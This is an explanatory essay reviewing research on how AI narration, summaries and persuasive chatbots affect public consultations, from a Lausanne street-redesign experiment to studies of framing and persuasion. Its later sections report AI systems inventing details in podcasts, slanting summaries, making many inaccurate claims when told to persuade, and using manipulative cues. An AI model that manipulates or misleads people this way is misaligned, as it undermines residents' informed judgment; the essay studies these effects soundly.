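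Participants then approved or disapproved of each of the six aspects, ranked the aspects by importance, and voted yes or no on the whole plan. Finally, they could send the city their own written proposals. Everyone could talk to the agents before voting, and almost everyone did, so the votes reflect the conversations as well as the briefing.

### What people remembered

| Outcome | Video | Web page |
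|---|---|---|
| Average length of recall answers | 22.3 words | 15.9 words |
| Named people who would benefit | 63% | 44% |
| Positive comments in written feedback | 68% | 53% |
| Personal concerns in written feedback | 36% | 47% |
| Voted yes on the whole plan | 97% | 95% |

The difference in recall was slightly above medium (Cohen's d = 0.58). If answer lengths follow a bell curve, a random viewer of the video wrote more than a random reader of the web page about 66% of the time. Longer answers aren't necessarily more accurate, and some people write more than others. But the earlier version of the paper reported that 11.7% of the web page's readers mixed up material from different topics, compared with 4.2% of the video's viewers, which suggests that the video left people with a better-organised memory of the plan.

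A smaller study in New Jersey, *Using Multi-Sensory and Multi-Dimensional Immersive Virtual Reality in Participatory Planning*, had similar results. Its 40 focus group participants recalled planning scenarios better, and reacted to them more emotionally, in multi-sensory virtual reality than in an ordinary presentation, which was a flat video with a spoken explanation. Video is therefore not always the more memorable option.

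Viewers of the Lausanne video more often repeated comparisons such as the ten bathtubs. That comparison restates the figure of 2,000 litres, but it also makes the paving sound impressive. A narrator could have said with equal accuracy that the ground can hold 20 millimetres of rain, since that is the depth of 2,000 litres spread over 100 square metres. Someone who remembers the bathtubs has a fair idea of the volume but can't tell whether the street would flood in a storm, which a resident with a cellar would probably care about more.

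In one section, viewers recalled the loss of parking less often than readers did, and the environmental benefits more often. A single difference among many remembered details could be chance. Still, it fits the research on vividness, because in the parts of the script that the paper prints, the scenes and sounds illustrate benefits: neighbours around a table, quieter traffic, water filtering through tiles. Residents given the same facts about parking and trees could remember the trade-off differently depending on whether they watched or read the briefing.

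### What people argued

The briefing also affected what people told the agents. Viewers of the video were 19 percentage points more likely than readers of the web page to name someone who would benefit from the redesign. One participant imagined that fruit trees "can turn the area into a meeting place", while a reader objected that nobody could carry "tons of fresh, cooled produce on the back of a bike". About 55% of the subjects readers raised with Flo lay outside the briefing's six topics, compared with 46% for viewers, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the briefings made no difference).

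In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers described the change as moving from "defensive reactions towards constructive deliberation". That description is too generous to the video. Planners have to work out how a shop will get its deliveries, and a consultation exists partly to raise such practical questions. A briefing that makes people think more about their neighbours and less about deliveries may improve the tone of a consultation but remove some of its most useful content.

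The written feedback was more positive after the video, although much of the praise was generic, like "I think it's a good plan". The evidence for this difference is weak because the researchers compared the two groups on five themes, and the p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after the correction for multiple tests that they applied to the rankings. About the same share of each group made constructive suggestions (38% and 37%).

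Results like these also depend on how researchers sort people's words into themes. The earlier version of the paper reported that readers of the web page expressed significantly more personal concerns in their feedback (p = 0.001). For the September 2026 version, Hausladen and colleagues sorted the feedback again with more explicit rules. Two AI models applied the rules, a third settled disagreements, and people checked the results. The gap was then 47% to 36%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The high agreement between the human reviewer and the AI models is only mildly reassuring, because the reviewer corrected the models' answers instead of sorting the feedback independently.

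If the difference in positive comments is real, it could mislead officials. Suppose two towns each send in 1,000 replies, one after watching the video and the other after reading the web page. About 680 replies from the first town would contain praise, compared with 530 from the second, although the towns would vote almost identically. Officials who had only the replies would conclude that the first town was much keener on the plan.

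### Why the vote barely moved

Almost everyone in both groups voted for the plan, 97% in the video group and 95% in the web page group, so the figures can't show that a vivid briefing changes what people remember and argue but not how they vote. About three people in the video group and five in the web page group did not vote yes. Even if all 99 viewers had voted yes, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

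Even without this ceiling, an experiment with about 100 people in each group could have reliably detected only a shift of about 20 percentage points or more on a plan that split opinion evenly. Most experiments on metaphor suggest a much smaller effect. The experiment could have detected a large fall in support, so there is some evidence that the video didn't put people off. Approval of the six aspects also hardly differed between the groups, and the only difference in the rankings, on traffic, was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

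The participants had little reason to vote no, since none of them would lose a parking space or pay for the work, and they had just talked to two agents that favoured the project. Hausladen and colleagues classed 50% of 64 comments about the real scheme on the website of the newspaper *24 heures* as negative, compared with 13.6% of participants' messages to the agents. They suggest that talking to an AI system may make people more constructive, but this comparison can't show that, because people who post under newspaper articles are often unhappy to begin with, and those in Lausanne were discussing their own streets and taxes.

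*Virtual reality reduces COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy in the wild* reports a randomised trial whose main result excludes people who already had the strongest possible intention to get vaccinated. Among the rest, intention rose by 9.3 points after a virtual reality experience and by 3.3 points after text and images. The trial measured intentions, not vaccinations, and its message was meant to persuade people, which a consultation briefing should not do. But the result makes it harder to assume that vivid presentation affects only memory.

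### The missing price

Neither briefing mentioned what the redesign would cost or how long the work would take. Lausanne's planning documents left out both, and the researchers reproduced the omissions. When participants talked to the agents, 36% asked about cost. Public spending was also the second most common theme in newspaper comments on the real project, after its design.

Leaving out the price was a framing choice that neither format could correct. The video improved people's memory of what the briefing contained, but people who remember a briefing well may feel it was complete even without a price. The agents had a prepared answer about cost, but only people who thought to ask could count on hearing it. Hausladen and colleagues argue for starting with a shared briefing instead of a chatbot partly because people often don't know what they are missing.

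Participants' questions can also reveal the gap to whoever wrote the briefing, which is one reason to test briefings before release. One person asked whether the new trees were well rooted, because urban trees often fail, and another asked who would pick up the leaves.

### Why the results can't be credited to analogies

The video differed from the web page in at least four ways: it had moving pictures, directional sound, landmarks tied to the facts, and a narrator instead of written text. It may also have contained more comparisons. Any of these could have improved recall, alone or in combination, so the experiment does not measure the separate effect of an analogy or a vivid detail.

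The reason viewers repeated the bathtub comparison more often depends on whether the web page also mentioned it. If it didn't, viewers repeated the comparison more simply because only they had heard it, which would be an effect of what the narrator chose to include. If it did, the narrator's presentation would explain the difference, because the same words became more memorable when spoken beside a splash of water. "Sponge" is also a metaphor, but it appeared in the name of a topic that both groups voted on, so comparing the groups can't show its effect.

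The researchers measured each outcome only once, in the same session as the briefing. Real consultations often stay open for weeks, and people who remember ten bathtubs after a few minutes may have forgotten them by the time they reply. But stories tend to fade from memory more slowly than statistics, so the difference between the video and the web page could also grow.

The comparison between Flo and Gustavo is also flawed because everyone met Flo first. By the time people reached Gustavo, they had asked their factual questions and may have been tired or more interested. The earlier version of the paper describes five people whose conversations with Gustavo were negative throughout and whom the agent could not get to consider another view. Those failures are a problem if the agent is meant to encourage reflection, but they also show that a persistent AI agent does not wear everyone down.

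### A real vote on a park in The Hague

Van Leeuwen, Hermans and colleagues (2018) tested immersive display in an actual decision, though without AI, in *Using Virtual Reality to Increase Civic Participation in Designing Public Spaces*. The Dutch city of The Hague invited residents to help create three designs for a public park and then vote on them. The study compared more than 1,300 voters who viewed the designs in virtual reality headsets, on phones, tablets or computers, or as paper plans. People who saw the designs in virtual reality reported significantly more engagement in the decision than people who used a computer at home or looked at paper plans.

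*Effectiveness of Virtual Reality in Participatory Urban Planning* (2018), a second paper on the project, reports that the headsets were as effective as the other displays at informing voters in the ballot. In an additional controlled experiment, headsets produced more engagement and more vivid memories than ordinary screens. Hausladen and colleagues, summarising the study, note that immersive display helped people recall more of a design but did not affect the accuracy of their recall, their confidence in their decision or the outcome of the ballot.

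This looks like the same gap between memory and voting as in the Lausanne experiment, and here the voters had a real stake. But the headset made all three park designs more vivid, so it probably gave none of them an advantage over the others. In the Lausanne experiment, the video promoted a single plan against the existing street, with its noisy engines. The park ballot suggests that vivid presentation may have little effect on a vote when every option gets it, but it doesn't show what happens when only one does.

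The devices may not explain the difference in engagement either. A support team helped people vote, and van Leeuwen and colleagues think its presence encouraged participation. People who tried a headset probably met the team more often than people who voted from home.

### An experiment that would isolate the analogy

To find out what an analogy does, researchers would have to keep the narrator, the voice, the pictures and the facts the same and change only the comparison. For the paving, three groups might hear these versions:

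- **Number only:** "The layer can hold up to 2,000 litres of water for every 100 square metres."
- **Bathtubs:** the same sentence, followed by "That is roughly ten bathtubs full."
- **Rain:** the same sentence, followed by "That is 20 millimetres of rain."

All three are accurate. If people remember the figure better after hearing about bathtubs or rain than after hearing the number alone, comparisons help memory. If support for the paving differs between the bathtub and rain groups, the narrator's choice of comparison affects opinion. A fourth group could hear a comparison that favours the other side, such as a 300-metre line of parked cars if the plan removed 50 parking spaces.

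One sentence in a long briefing may have little effect, so another part of the experiment should vary a comparison that runs through the whole script. One narrator could compare the street to a living room and another to an artery, with the same facts in the same order. The experiment should test each version as both text and audio to show whether a voice strengthens the comparison's effect. An AI system should write the scripts, because nobody yet knows whether its analogies affect people the way human ones do.

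The proposal should divide opinion, and the participants should include people who would lose something if it were adopted. Researchers would ask participants for their views before the briefing, straight afterwards and again a few weeks later. They would also hold a vote before anyone talked to an AI agent, and only a randomly chosen half of participants would talk to one.

Such an experiment would need many more people than the one on Lausanne's street. About 50 in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference in recall as large as the one in Lausanne. Detecting a rise in support from 50% to 54%, the average effect of a metaphor in the meta-analysis by Brugman and colleagues, would take about 2,400 in each group. Small studies of narrated briefings will therefore tend to detect effects on memory but miss effects on votes, even where both exist.

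## How AI summaries and narration add a slant of their own

In the Lausanne experiment, the AI agents argued for the redesign because people had written answers for them that supported it. AI output can also have an unprompted slant, which comes from the model itself. Researchers have found such slants in AI summaries of news, history and public opinion. The slants are usually modest, their direction varies between models, and some recent tools remove more political slant from their sources than they add.

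A narrated briefing goes through several stages, and its meaning can shift at each one. In Straight Arrow's *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift*, Parsa Hejabi, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, describes four:

1. **Extraction.** The system picks out the main information and may miss some of it.
2. **Ranking.** It decides which points matter most and may give one perspective too much weight.
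3. **Scripting.** It adds transitions, explanations and conclusions, and may invent connecting details or irrelevant metaphors.
4. **Voicing.** A synthetic voice reads the script, and its tone or pacing may add emotion that the source didn't have.

Suppose a council writes in a report that some of the new street trees will probably die in dry summers. The system could drop that sentence, leave it until the eleventh minute of a podcast, follow it with a joke about watering cans, or read it in a cheerful voice.

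### Whose opinions get into a summary

Extraction and ranking are hardest to do fairly when the source is many people's opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and indicated whether they thought it differed from most people's. The models summarised the opinions, and a separate model scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

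Every model captured the self-described minority opinions less well than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. These gaps are small, but the best and worst of the 18 models in the main benchmark differed by only about 0.07 in overall score. When the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap almost disappeared for opinions picked at random.

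The two methods mostly identified different people. Many who thought they were in a minority held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". A summary may therefore leave people out because of how they write as well as what they think, much as Young said meetings do. The scoring model's ratings are rough, correlating at only about 0.48 with those of human readers.

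A narrator given only the council's plan must think of the objections itself. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar task by asking models how to change proposed US federal regulations and comparing their answers with real public comments. Only 18–30% of the AI feedback matched points people had made. Most models overlapped most with the claims of government commenters (up to 68%) and least with those of labour unions (as low as 26%). Telling a model to take on a persona did not solve the problem.

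The AI feedback also had fewer citations and fewer arguments from lived experience. These were AI-written comments, not summaries, so a model given a union's letter might represent the union better. But a council that asks an AI narrator to "add the main concerns" to its own plan may get the concerns that other officials would raise.

### A podcast made from a blank page

Scripting gives a narrator the most freedom. In *AI-generated podcasts* (2026), Jill Walker Rettberg, a media scholar at the University of Bergen, examined how Google's NotebookLM uses that freedom. She uploaded several documents, and the tool turned them into conversations between two synthetic voices. She generated 20 of the podcasts from a PDF containing a single blank page.

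Most of them sounded convincing, but in some the voices read out parts of a hidden template, such as placeholders for the topic and an instruction to include a "specific detail or quote that the listener will find memorable or surprising". In another, a voice read out a warning, supposedly from the blank document, that "the conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance".

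The instruction appears to come from Google's developers, so the slant isn't strictly the model's own, but a council that uploaded a plan wouldn't have asked for it either. It makes the tool look for memorable details, whether or not they convey the main point. If the document contains nothing surprising, the tool may make something up.

Rettberg also uploaded the Norwegian-language papers for a 2024 meeting of her university's humanities faculty board. The podcast placed the faculty "here in the US" and described its income as a pie chart with a big slice of student fees, a smaller slice of government funding and slivers of donations and grants. Norwegian public universities don't charge European students tuition, and most of their income comes from the government.

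This factual error also changes what the problem seems to be. A listener who believes the faculty depends on fees will think it needs more paying students, while one who knows the state funds it may look to the ministry. An AI narrator explaining a Norwegian or British town's budget could bring in American assumptions in the same way, and residents who don't know how their council raises money would have no reason to object.

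The voices sounded enthusiastic about everything, including a chemistry textbook from 1817, and never objected to a document's claims. In a podcast made only from a council's plan, both voices would probably praise the plan without criticising it. Rettberg's study is a close reading of one product, based on five documents and the tool's default format, so it can't show how common these faults are.

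Straight Arrow asked reporters to listen to NotebookLM podcasts made from their own articles, and their reactions were mixed. Gabriela Flores had written about two infrastructure projects in New York. The podcast concentrated on one of them, partly took the protesters' side, and suggested reasons for the mayor's choice that weren't in her article. It also compared that choice to "pouring concrete over a time capsule". Jessica Craig, an epidemiologist and health reporter, thought the podcast about her article on vaccines covered every viewpoint without steering the listener. She liked a metaphor it added, in which the immune system is a "sleepy security guard" and the vaccine contains a siren.

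The AI system added both metaphors unprompted. It used the guard to explain how something works and the time capsule to judge a decision. Even the guard metaphor isn't completely neutral, because describing a guard as asleep on duty implies that an alarm is needed.

*On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) measured how closely AI-written podcast scripts follow their sources. Five models wrote scripts from 1,500 documents, and GPT-4o rated each speaker's turn from 1 (entirely unsupported by the document) to 5 (fully supported). GPT-4o's own scripts scored highest, at 3.89 on average. Across the models, scripts based on policy documents scored best, at 4.05, and those based on academic papers worst, at 3.38. This is mildly encouraging for councils, although newer models have replaced all five.

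A statement can be true even if the source document doesn't support it. NotebookLM's script about a well-known 2017 AI paper correctly mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy, though that can't have been in the paper. In a consultation, adding a true fact from outside the document could still be a problem, because it may help one side.

There is much less evidence about voicing. Dutta and colleagues studied transcripts, so most of what is known comes from listeners' impressions. Miranda Dunlap noticed that the voices presenting her article about a flood relief plan kept expressing shock at how "crazy" the story was, when only parts of it were surprising. An editor who approved the script without listening to the recording could miss this problem.

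### Counting framed summaries

To find out how often AI summaries frame an issue, researchers need a definition they can apply to thousands of texts. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, count a summary as framed if it presents the story through an identifiable interpretive lens, whether through emphasis, omission, evaluative wording, or the way it assigns causes and responsibility. In one of their examples, a human-written summary reports a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The AI summary of the same article opens by describing "a growing scandal".

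They examined 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Three AI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and a human expert checked 320 of them. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, but also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had called unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the totals:

corrected rate = 0.778 × p + 0.163 × (1 − p)

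Here p is the share of summaries that the AI models classified as framed. If they classified half as framed, the corrected rate would be about 47%. The formula can only give rates between 16% and 78%, so the method understates the difference between a very neutral system and a very slanted one.

Human writers framed about 53% of the political stories and 31% of those on health and science. Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, often exceeded both figures. Small models often framed less, partly because their summaries were too poor to express a clear frame. Models trained on the BBC's summaries also framed less than the same models without that training.

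If human-written BBC summaries frame half of all political stories, the civil servant's text that an AI narrator would replace wouldn't be neutral either. Each summary was only one sentence long, which left no room for a second perspective. A longer briefing has room for one, though the narrator may not include it.

### Why a change of tone is a poor measure of framing

Another common method compares the emotional tone of a source with that of its summary. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, a study from the University of California, San Diego, labelled each text positive, negative or neutral and calculated a framing-change rate:

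φ = (1/n) × Σ I(f_c ≠ f_s)

In this formula, n is the number of texts, f_c is the source's label and f_s is the summary's label. I equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. If 22 of 100 summaries have a different label from their source, φ is 22%.

The average was 21.86% across four models and two kinds of text, news interviews and Amazon reviews. Without Phi-3-mini, a small model, it would have been about 19%. The other models were GPT-3.5 and two small versions of Llama 3, so the figure comes from an earlier generation of AI. In the news interviews, most changes were between neutral and either positive or negative, and almost none of the summaries turned a positive text negative or the reverse.

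Tone is a poor measure of framing. "The trees will keep older residents cool" and "The trees will bring customers to the shops" are both positive, so a narrator that replaced one with the other would score zero for change in tone, although it had changed the subject from health to trade. Similarly, describing crime as a beast and describing it as a virus are equally negative. The tone score can also change while the argument stays the same. If a summary of a furious letter about bin collections leaves out the insults, the tone label may change from negative to neutral even though the complaint is intact.

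### What newer tools do to the news

The largest recent measurement gives a more favourable picture. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), Xia, Batorski and colleagues collected 41,331 summaries from the AI tools in the Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet browsers. The summaries, collected in February and March 2026, covered 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets.

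| Feature | Summaries that toned it down, where the article had it | Summaries that added it, where the article didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

On average, the articles fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The tools removed slant much more often than they introduced it, which is strong evidence that AI summaries do not generally make political text more partisan.

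The tempering differed by party, though. The summaries tempered 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those that criticised them. For Democrats, the two figures were close, at 34.9% and 33.3%. At these rates, if 100 favourable and 100 critical articles about Republicans were summarised, about 59 of the favourable ones and 77 of the critical ones would not be tempered. A balanced set of articles would thus produce a somewhat critical set of summaries, even if no summary added any criticism. Xia, Batorski and colleagues think this may reflect differences in how the articles express support and criticism.

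Toning down what people wrote can also slant a summary. If residents are angry because the council has ignored them for years, a calm summary of their letters leaves out part of their message. The summaries were also less engaging than the originals for 78% of the most engaging articles.

That is almost the opposite of what Rettberg and the reporters heard, even though both Chrome's summaries and NotebookLM's podcasts use Google's Gemini models. The instructions and the format probably explain much of the difference. If a council tests an AI system's written summaries and finds them neutral, it can't assume the system's podcasts will be neutral too.

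### Which way models lean

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, also found that AI summaries tend towards the political centre. They asked nine models to summarise 1,000 articles, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. One of the nine, Gemini 3 Pro, also labelled the leaning of every summary. When asked to be faithful, even the best model, Grok 4, matched its source's leaning only 44% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

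The models also did worse when asked to write from the right than from the left. The judge correctly identified the slant of 89% of GPT-5's left-leaning summaries, but only 61% of its right-leaning ones. It classed most of the rest as centrist. The judge might just be better at spotting left-wing language. But if the difference is real, a council that asks an AI narrator to write the case for each side could get one strong case and one weak one. Chong and Druckman's experiments suggest that the weak case would then do little to help its side.

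Different models' summaries lean in different political directions. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles in random order and measured the leaning of the combined summary. An even-handed summary would have scored about 0.33 for each leaning. Llama 3 models scored between 0.50 and 0.56 for the right. Smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, while the largest was right of centre.

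This partly supports the worry about a hundred councils all using the same model. Their texts would probably share a slant, but nobody could predict its direction just from knowing that an AI wrote them, and upgrading to a larger version of the model might reverse it.

### What survives when AI retells AI text

A briefing may pass through several AI systems before a resident hears it. One might summarise an earlier consultation, a second might write a script from the summary, and a third might adapt the script for audio. The relay experiments by Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked what content remains after passing through such a chain.

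One of the texts tested was an invented news story about a city that plans to spend $4.7 million on three libraries. On average, 8.8 of its 26 details survived 100 relays, and most of the losses came in the first 20. The city's name always survived, but the council's 6–3 vote survived in only 30% of chains. Hedges disappeared fastest, and about half were gone after one relay. Even in a chain of two or three systems, then, a warning that the budget is "likely to increase" may reach residents as a plain statement or not at all.

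Another text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data. The texts at the end of the chain kept, on average, fewer than one of the three, and only 59% still acknowledged that each approach had drawbacks. Later versions tended to present a tidy framework of factors to consider instead of people who disagreed, so a reader would learn what the issue involves without learning that it was disputed.

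When a text contained four competing arguments, the more persuasive ones kept about 25% of their content and the weaker ones 14%. Arguments for and against the proposal survived about equally well, so the chain had little overall political bias. But a weak argument in these experiments was one that doesn't readily occur to most people, which in a consultation could be a wheelchair user's point about where tree roots will lift the pavement.

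After 100 relays, 96% of the texts that had begun as an anxious post about a new job were still mainly anxious. When the researchers then asked the model to share the text with a human reader, the figure fell to 27%, and most of the rest became hopeful. All the relays used one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. But an AI narrator always writes for people, so it may turn worries in its sources into reassurance even when it is the only step in the chain.

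### Whether an unprompted slant changes opinions

All these studies measured the text, but readers might not respond to a slight lean. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers do in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, with 1,912 people chosen to resemble the American population. Everyone read summaries of the two events that Karell and colleagues had used: the Seattle strike and the 1968 student protests, which led universities to create ethnic studies departments.

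The summaries came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote three versions. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions. All the versions were factually accurate. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

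| Summary | Average opinion | Cohen's d, compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. An effect of 0.14 is small, about the same as the average effect of a metaphor in Sopory and Dillard's analysis.

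The evidence for the default effect is fragile. When the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries made no significant difference in any group. Smaller groups make a small effect harder to detect, but a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was no effect within the groups. The liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. The conservative version significantly moved only conservatives.

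Wikipedia isn't a perfectly neutral standard either. The experiment shows that two accurate accounts of the same events can leave readers with slightly different opinions, but it can't show which account is fairer.

It also covered only two events and one model, released in 2024. Both events were left-wing protests, so a sympathetic account of either would tend to sound liberal. To check this, Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black riots, and its default summaries still tended to have a liberal framing. They did not test whether those summaries changed anyone's opinions.

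Participants answered straight after reading, so the effect may fade before a consultation closes. Even so, someone who reads an AI summary may learn more facts from it, as Karell and colleagues found, and also take on a little of its slant. Checking the summary for errors wouldn't prevent that, because the summaries in this experiment contained no errors.

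## What persuades people in AI conversations and how long it lasts

An AI system has more chances to change a resident's mind in a conversation than in a written summary, because she can object and it can answer. Several large experiments have tested such conversations. The largest found that factual claims persuaded people more than stories or moral appeals did, and that more than half of the persuasive effect had faded a month later. But the models in that experiment were instructed to persuade, and they selected which facts to mention.

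### Eight instructions for making the same case

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments with 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, who gave 76,977 responses. The experiments used 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation.

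The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random:

- **Basic:** be as persuasive as you can.
- **Information:** present a lot of facts and evidence.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the listener's own moral values.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the listener's views before arguing.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially similar people.
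- **Debate:** use rhetorical techniques from the British Parliament.
- **Free choice:** use any of the above, or none.

The basic instruction, which told the model to be persuasive, moved opinion by 8.3 points. The instruction to use information moved it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, so storytelling can't have added more than that. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

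Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such strategies may work less well for an AI system than for a person, for example if people think it lacks empathy. Storytelling is an awkward case because a model has no personal experiences to share. The result therefore provides little evidence about how persuasive a witness is when she tells a citizens' assembly about her own life.

### More facts, more of them wrong

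To explain the advantage, the researchers measured information density, the number of checkable claims a model made in a conversation, such as "shade cools the asphalt by seven degrees" but not "trees make a street nicer." Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the conditions they tested.

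New information is a plausible cause. Experiments on election campaigns have found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know little about. But the researchers randomized the instructions they gave the models, not the number of claims the models made, and an instruction to use facts may also have made a model sound more expert.

A second AI system checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but the share fell when the most persuasive models had the information instruction:

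| Model | Accurate claims, information instruction | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. At those rates, a listener would hear nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

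The same trade-off appeared between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. An update could therefore make a council's chatbot more persuasive and less reliable even if the council didn't change its instructions.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, as models continued after running out of solid evidence. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the error rates are out of date. A narrator restricted to a council's documents should also make fewer mistakes, as the agents in the Lausanne experiment did.

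### Choosing the facts is a way of framing

The experiments can't show that facts persuade people and frames don't, because the models argued for one side whichever instruction they had. A model told to use facts about street trees might make 25 claims about heat, air quality and rainwater and none about parking. Every claim could be true, but the selection would still be framing in Entman's sense. In the weighted-sum model of opinion, each new fact about shade can give shade more weight or add another consideration on the same side.

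The eight instructions changed the facts and the presentation together, so the results can't separate the influence of one from the other. To do that, researchers would have to keep the facts the same and change only the emphasis, or compare a balanced set of facts with a selective one. Moral reframing did worse than a basic instruction, but that instruction moved people by more than eight points, so the comparison doesn't show that moral reframing had no effect.

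*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one option. The comparison group didn't talk to an AI and instead flipped over information cards on a screen. The researchers had deliberately picked cards that made one option look better, so this group's information was slanted too.

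The study also counted manipulative cues, such as attempts to exploit people's biases. The frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A council that searched its chatbot's transcripts for manipulative language would therefore get a poor estimate of the chatbot's influence.

### Newer models don't all gain from facts

The advantage of the information instruction has not held up across newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using the issues of a $15 minimum wage in the United States and lower, in-state college fees for illegal immigrants. They compared the information instruction, copied from the *Science* experiments, with a plain instruction to persuade.

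Neither instruction was better overall. The table shows how many percentage points the share of people siding with the chatbot rose in the second experiment (November 2025).

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Most of these gaps are small compared with their margins of error. The drop for GPT-5 is the exception, and GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in the first experiment. The claim that facts persuade best therefore has strong support for models released up to early 2025, but it isn't a general rule about AI.

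Chen and colleagues then looked for strategies associated with larger changes of opinion. An AI model rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies. Calls to action, such as urging someone to sign a petition, had the strongest association, with each extra rating point linked to 0.38 more movement on a five-point opinion scale. Using named sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change. People's opinions changed less when the AI they were talking to rebutted them or hedged.

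This analysis was exploratory, and the causation may be reversed. A model might suggest a petition because the person has already been persuaded, and keep rebutting someone who still disagrees. If hedging does weaken persuasion, though, a campaigner has a reason to leave out qualifications that a fair briefing needs.

### AI systems compared with human persuaders

The earlier studies found AI and humans almost equally persuasive on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. Results varied widely between studies, and 12 comparisons were too few to establish why. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

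Chen and colleagues found that chatbots using August 2025 models were more persuasive than a campaign video. On college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns, so the two groups spent different amounts of time on the subject, and only the chatbot group could reply.

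Conversation itself seems to make AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. A council that replaces an AI-written leaflet with a chatbot may therefore increase the influence of its material.

### When nobody tells the model to persuade

An AI narrator in a consultation should not be instructed to persuade anyone. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how much such instructions matter in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Most people talked to a model for three minutes before answering. The researchers chose models that leaned clearly left or right on the topic. Some models were instructed to argue for that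 side, while others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

Chatbots told to argue shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points more than chatbots that conversed naturally. Natural conversation had no detectable effect, even though the models leaned one way. Chatbots told to present both sides also had no detectable effect compared with no conversation.

This is the best evidence that unprompted slant does little harm in a short chat, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. On a question that split opinion evenly, the results are consistent with a gap of up to about 4 points between people who talked to left-leaning and right-leaning models, which is about the average effect of a metaphor. Shu and colleagues did find a small effect from GPT-4o's default history summaries. Chatbot users also choose what to ask, while readers of a briefing get material that someone has already selected.

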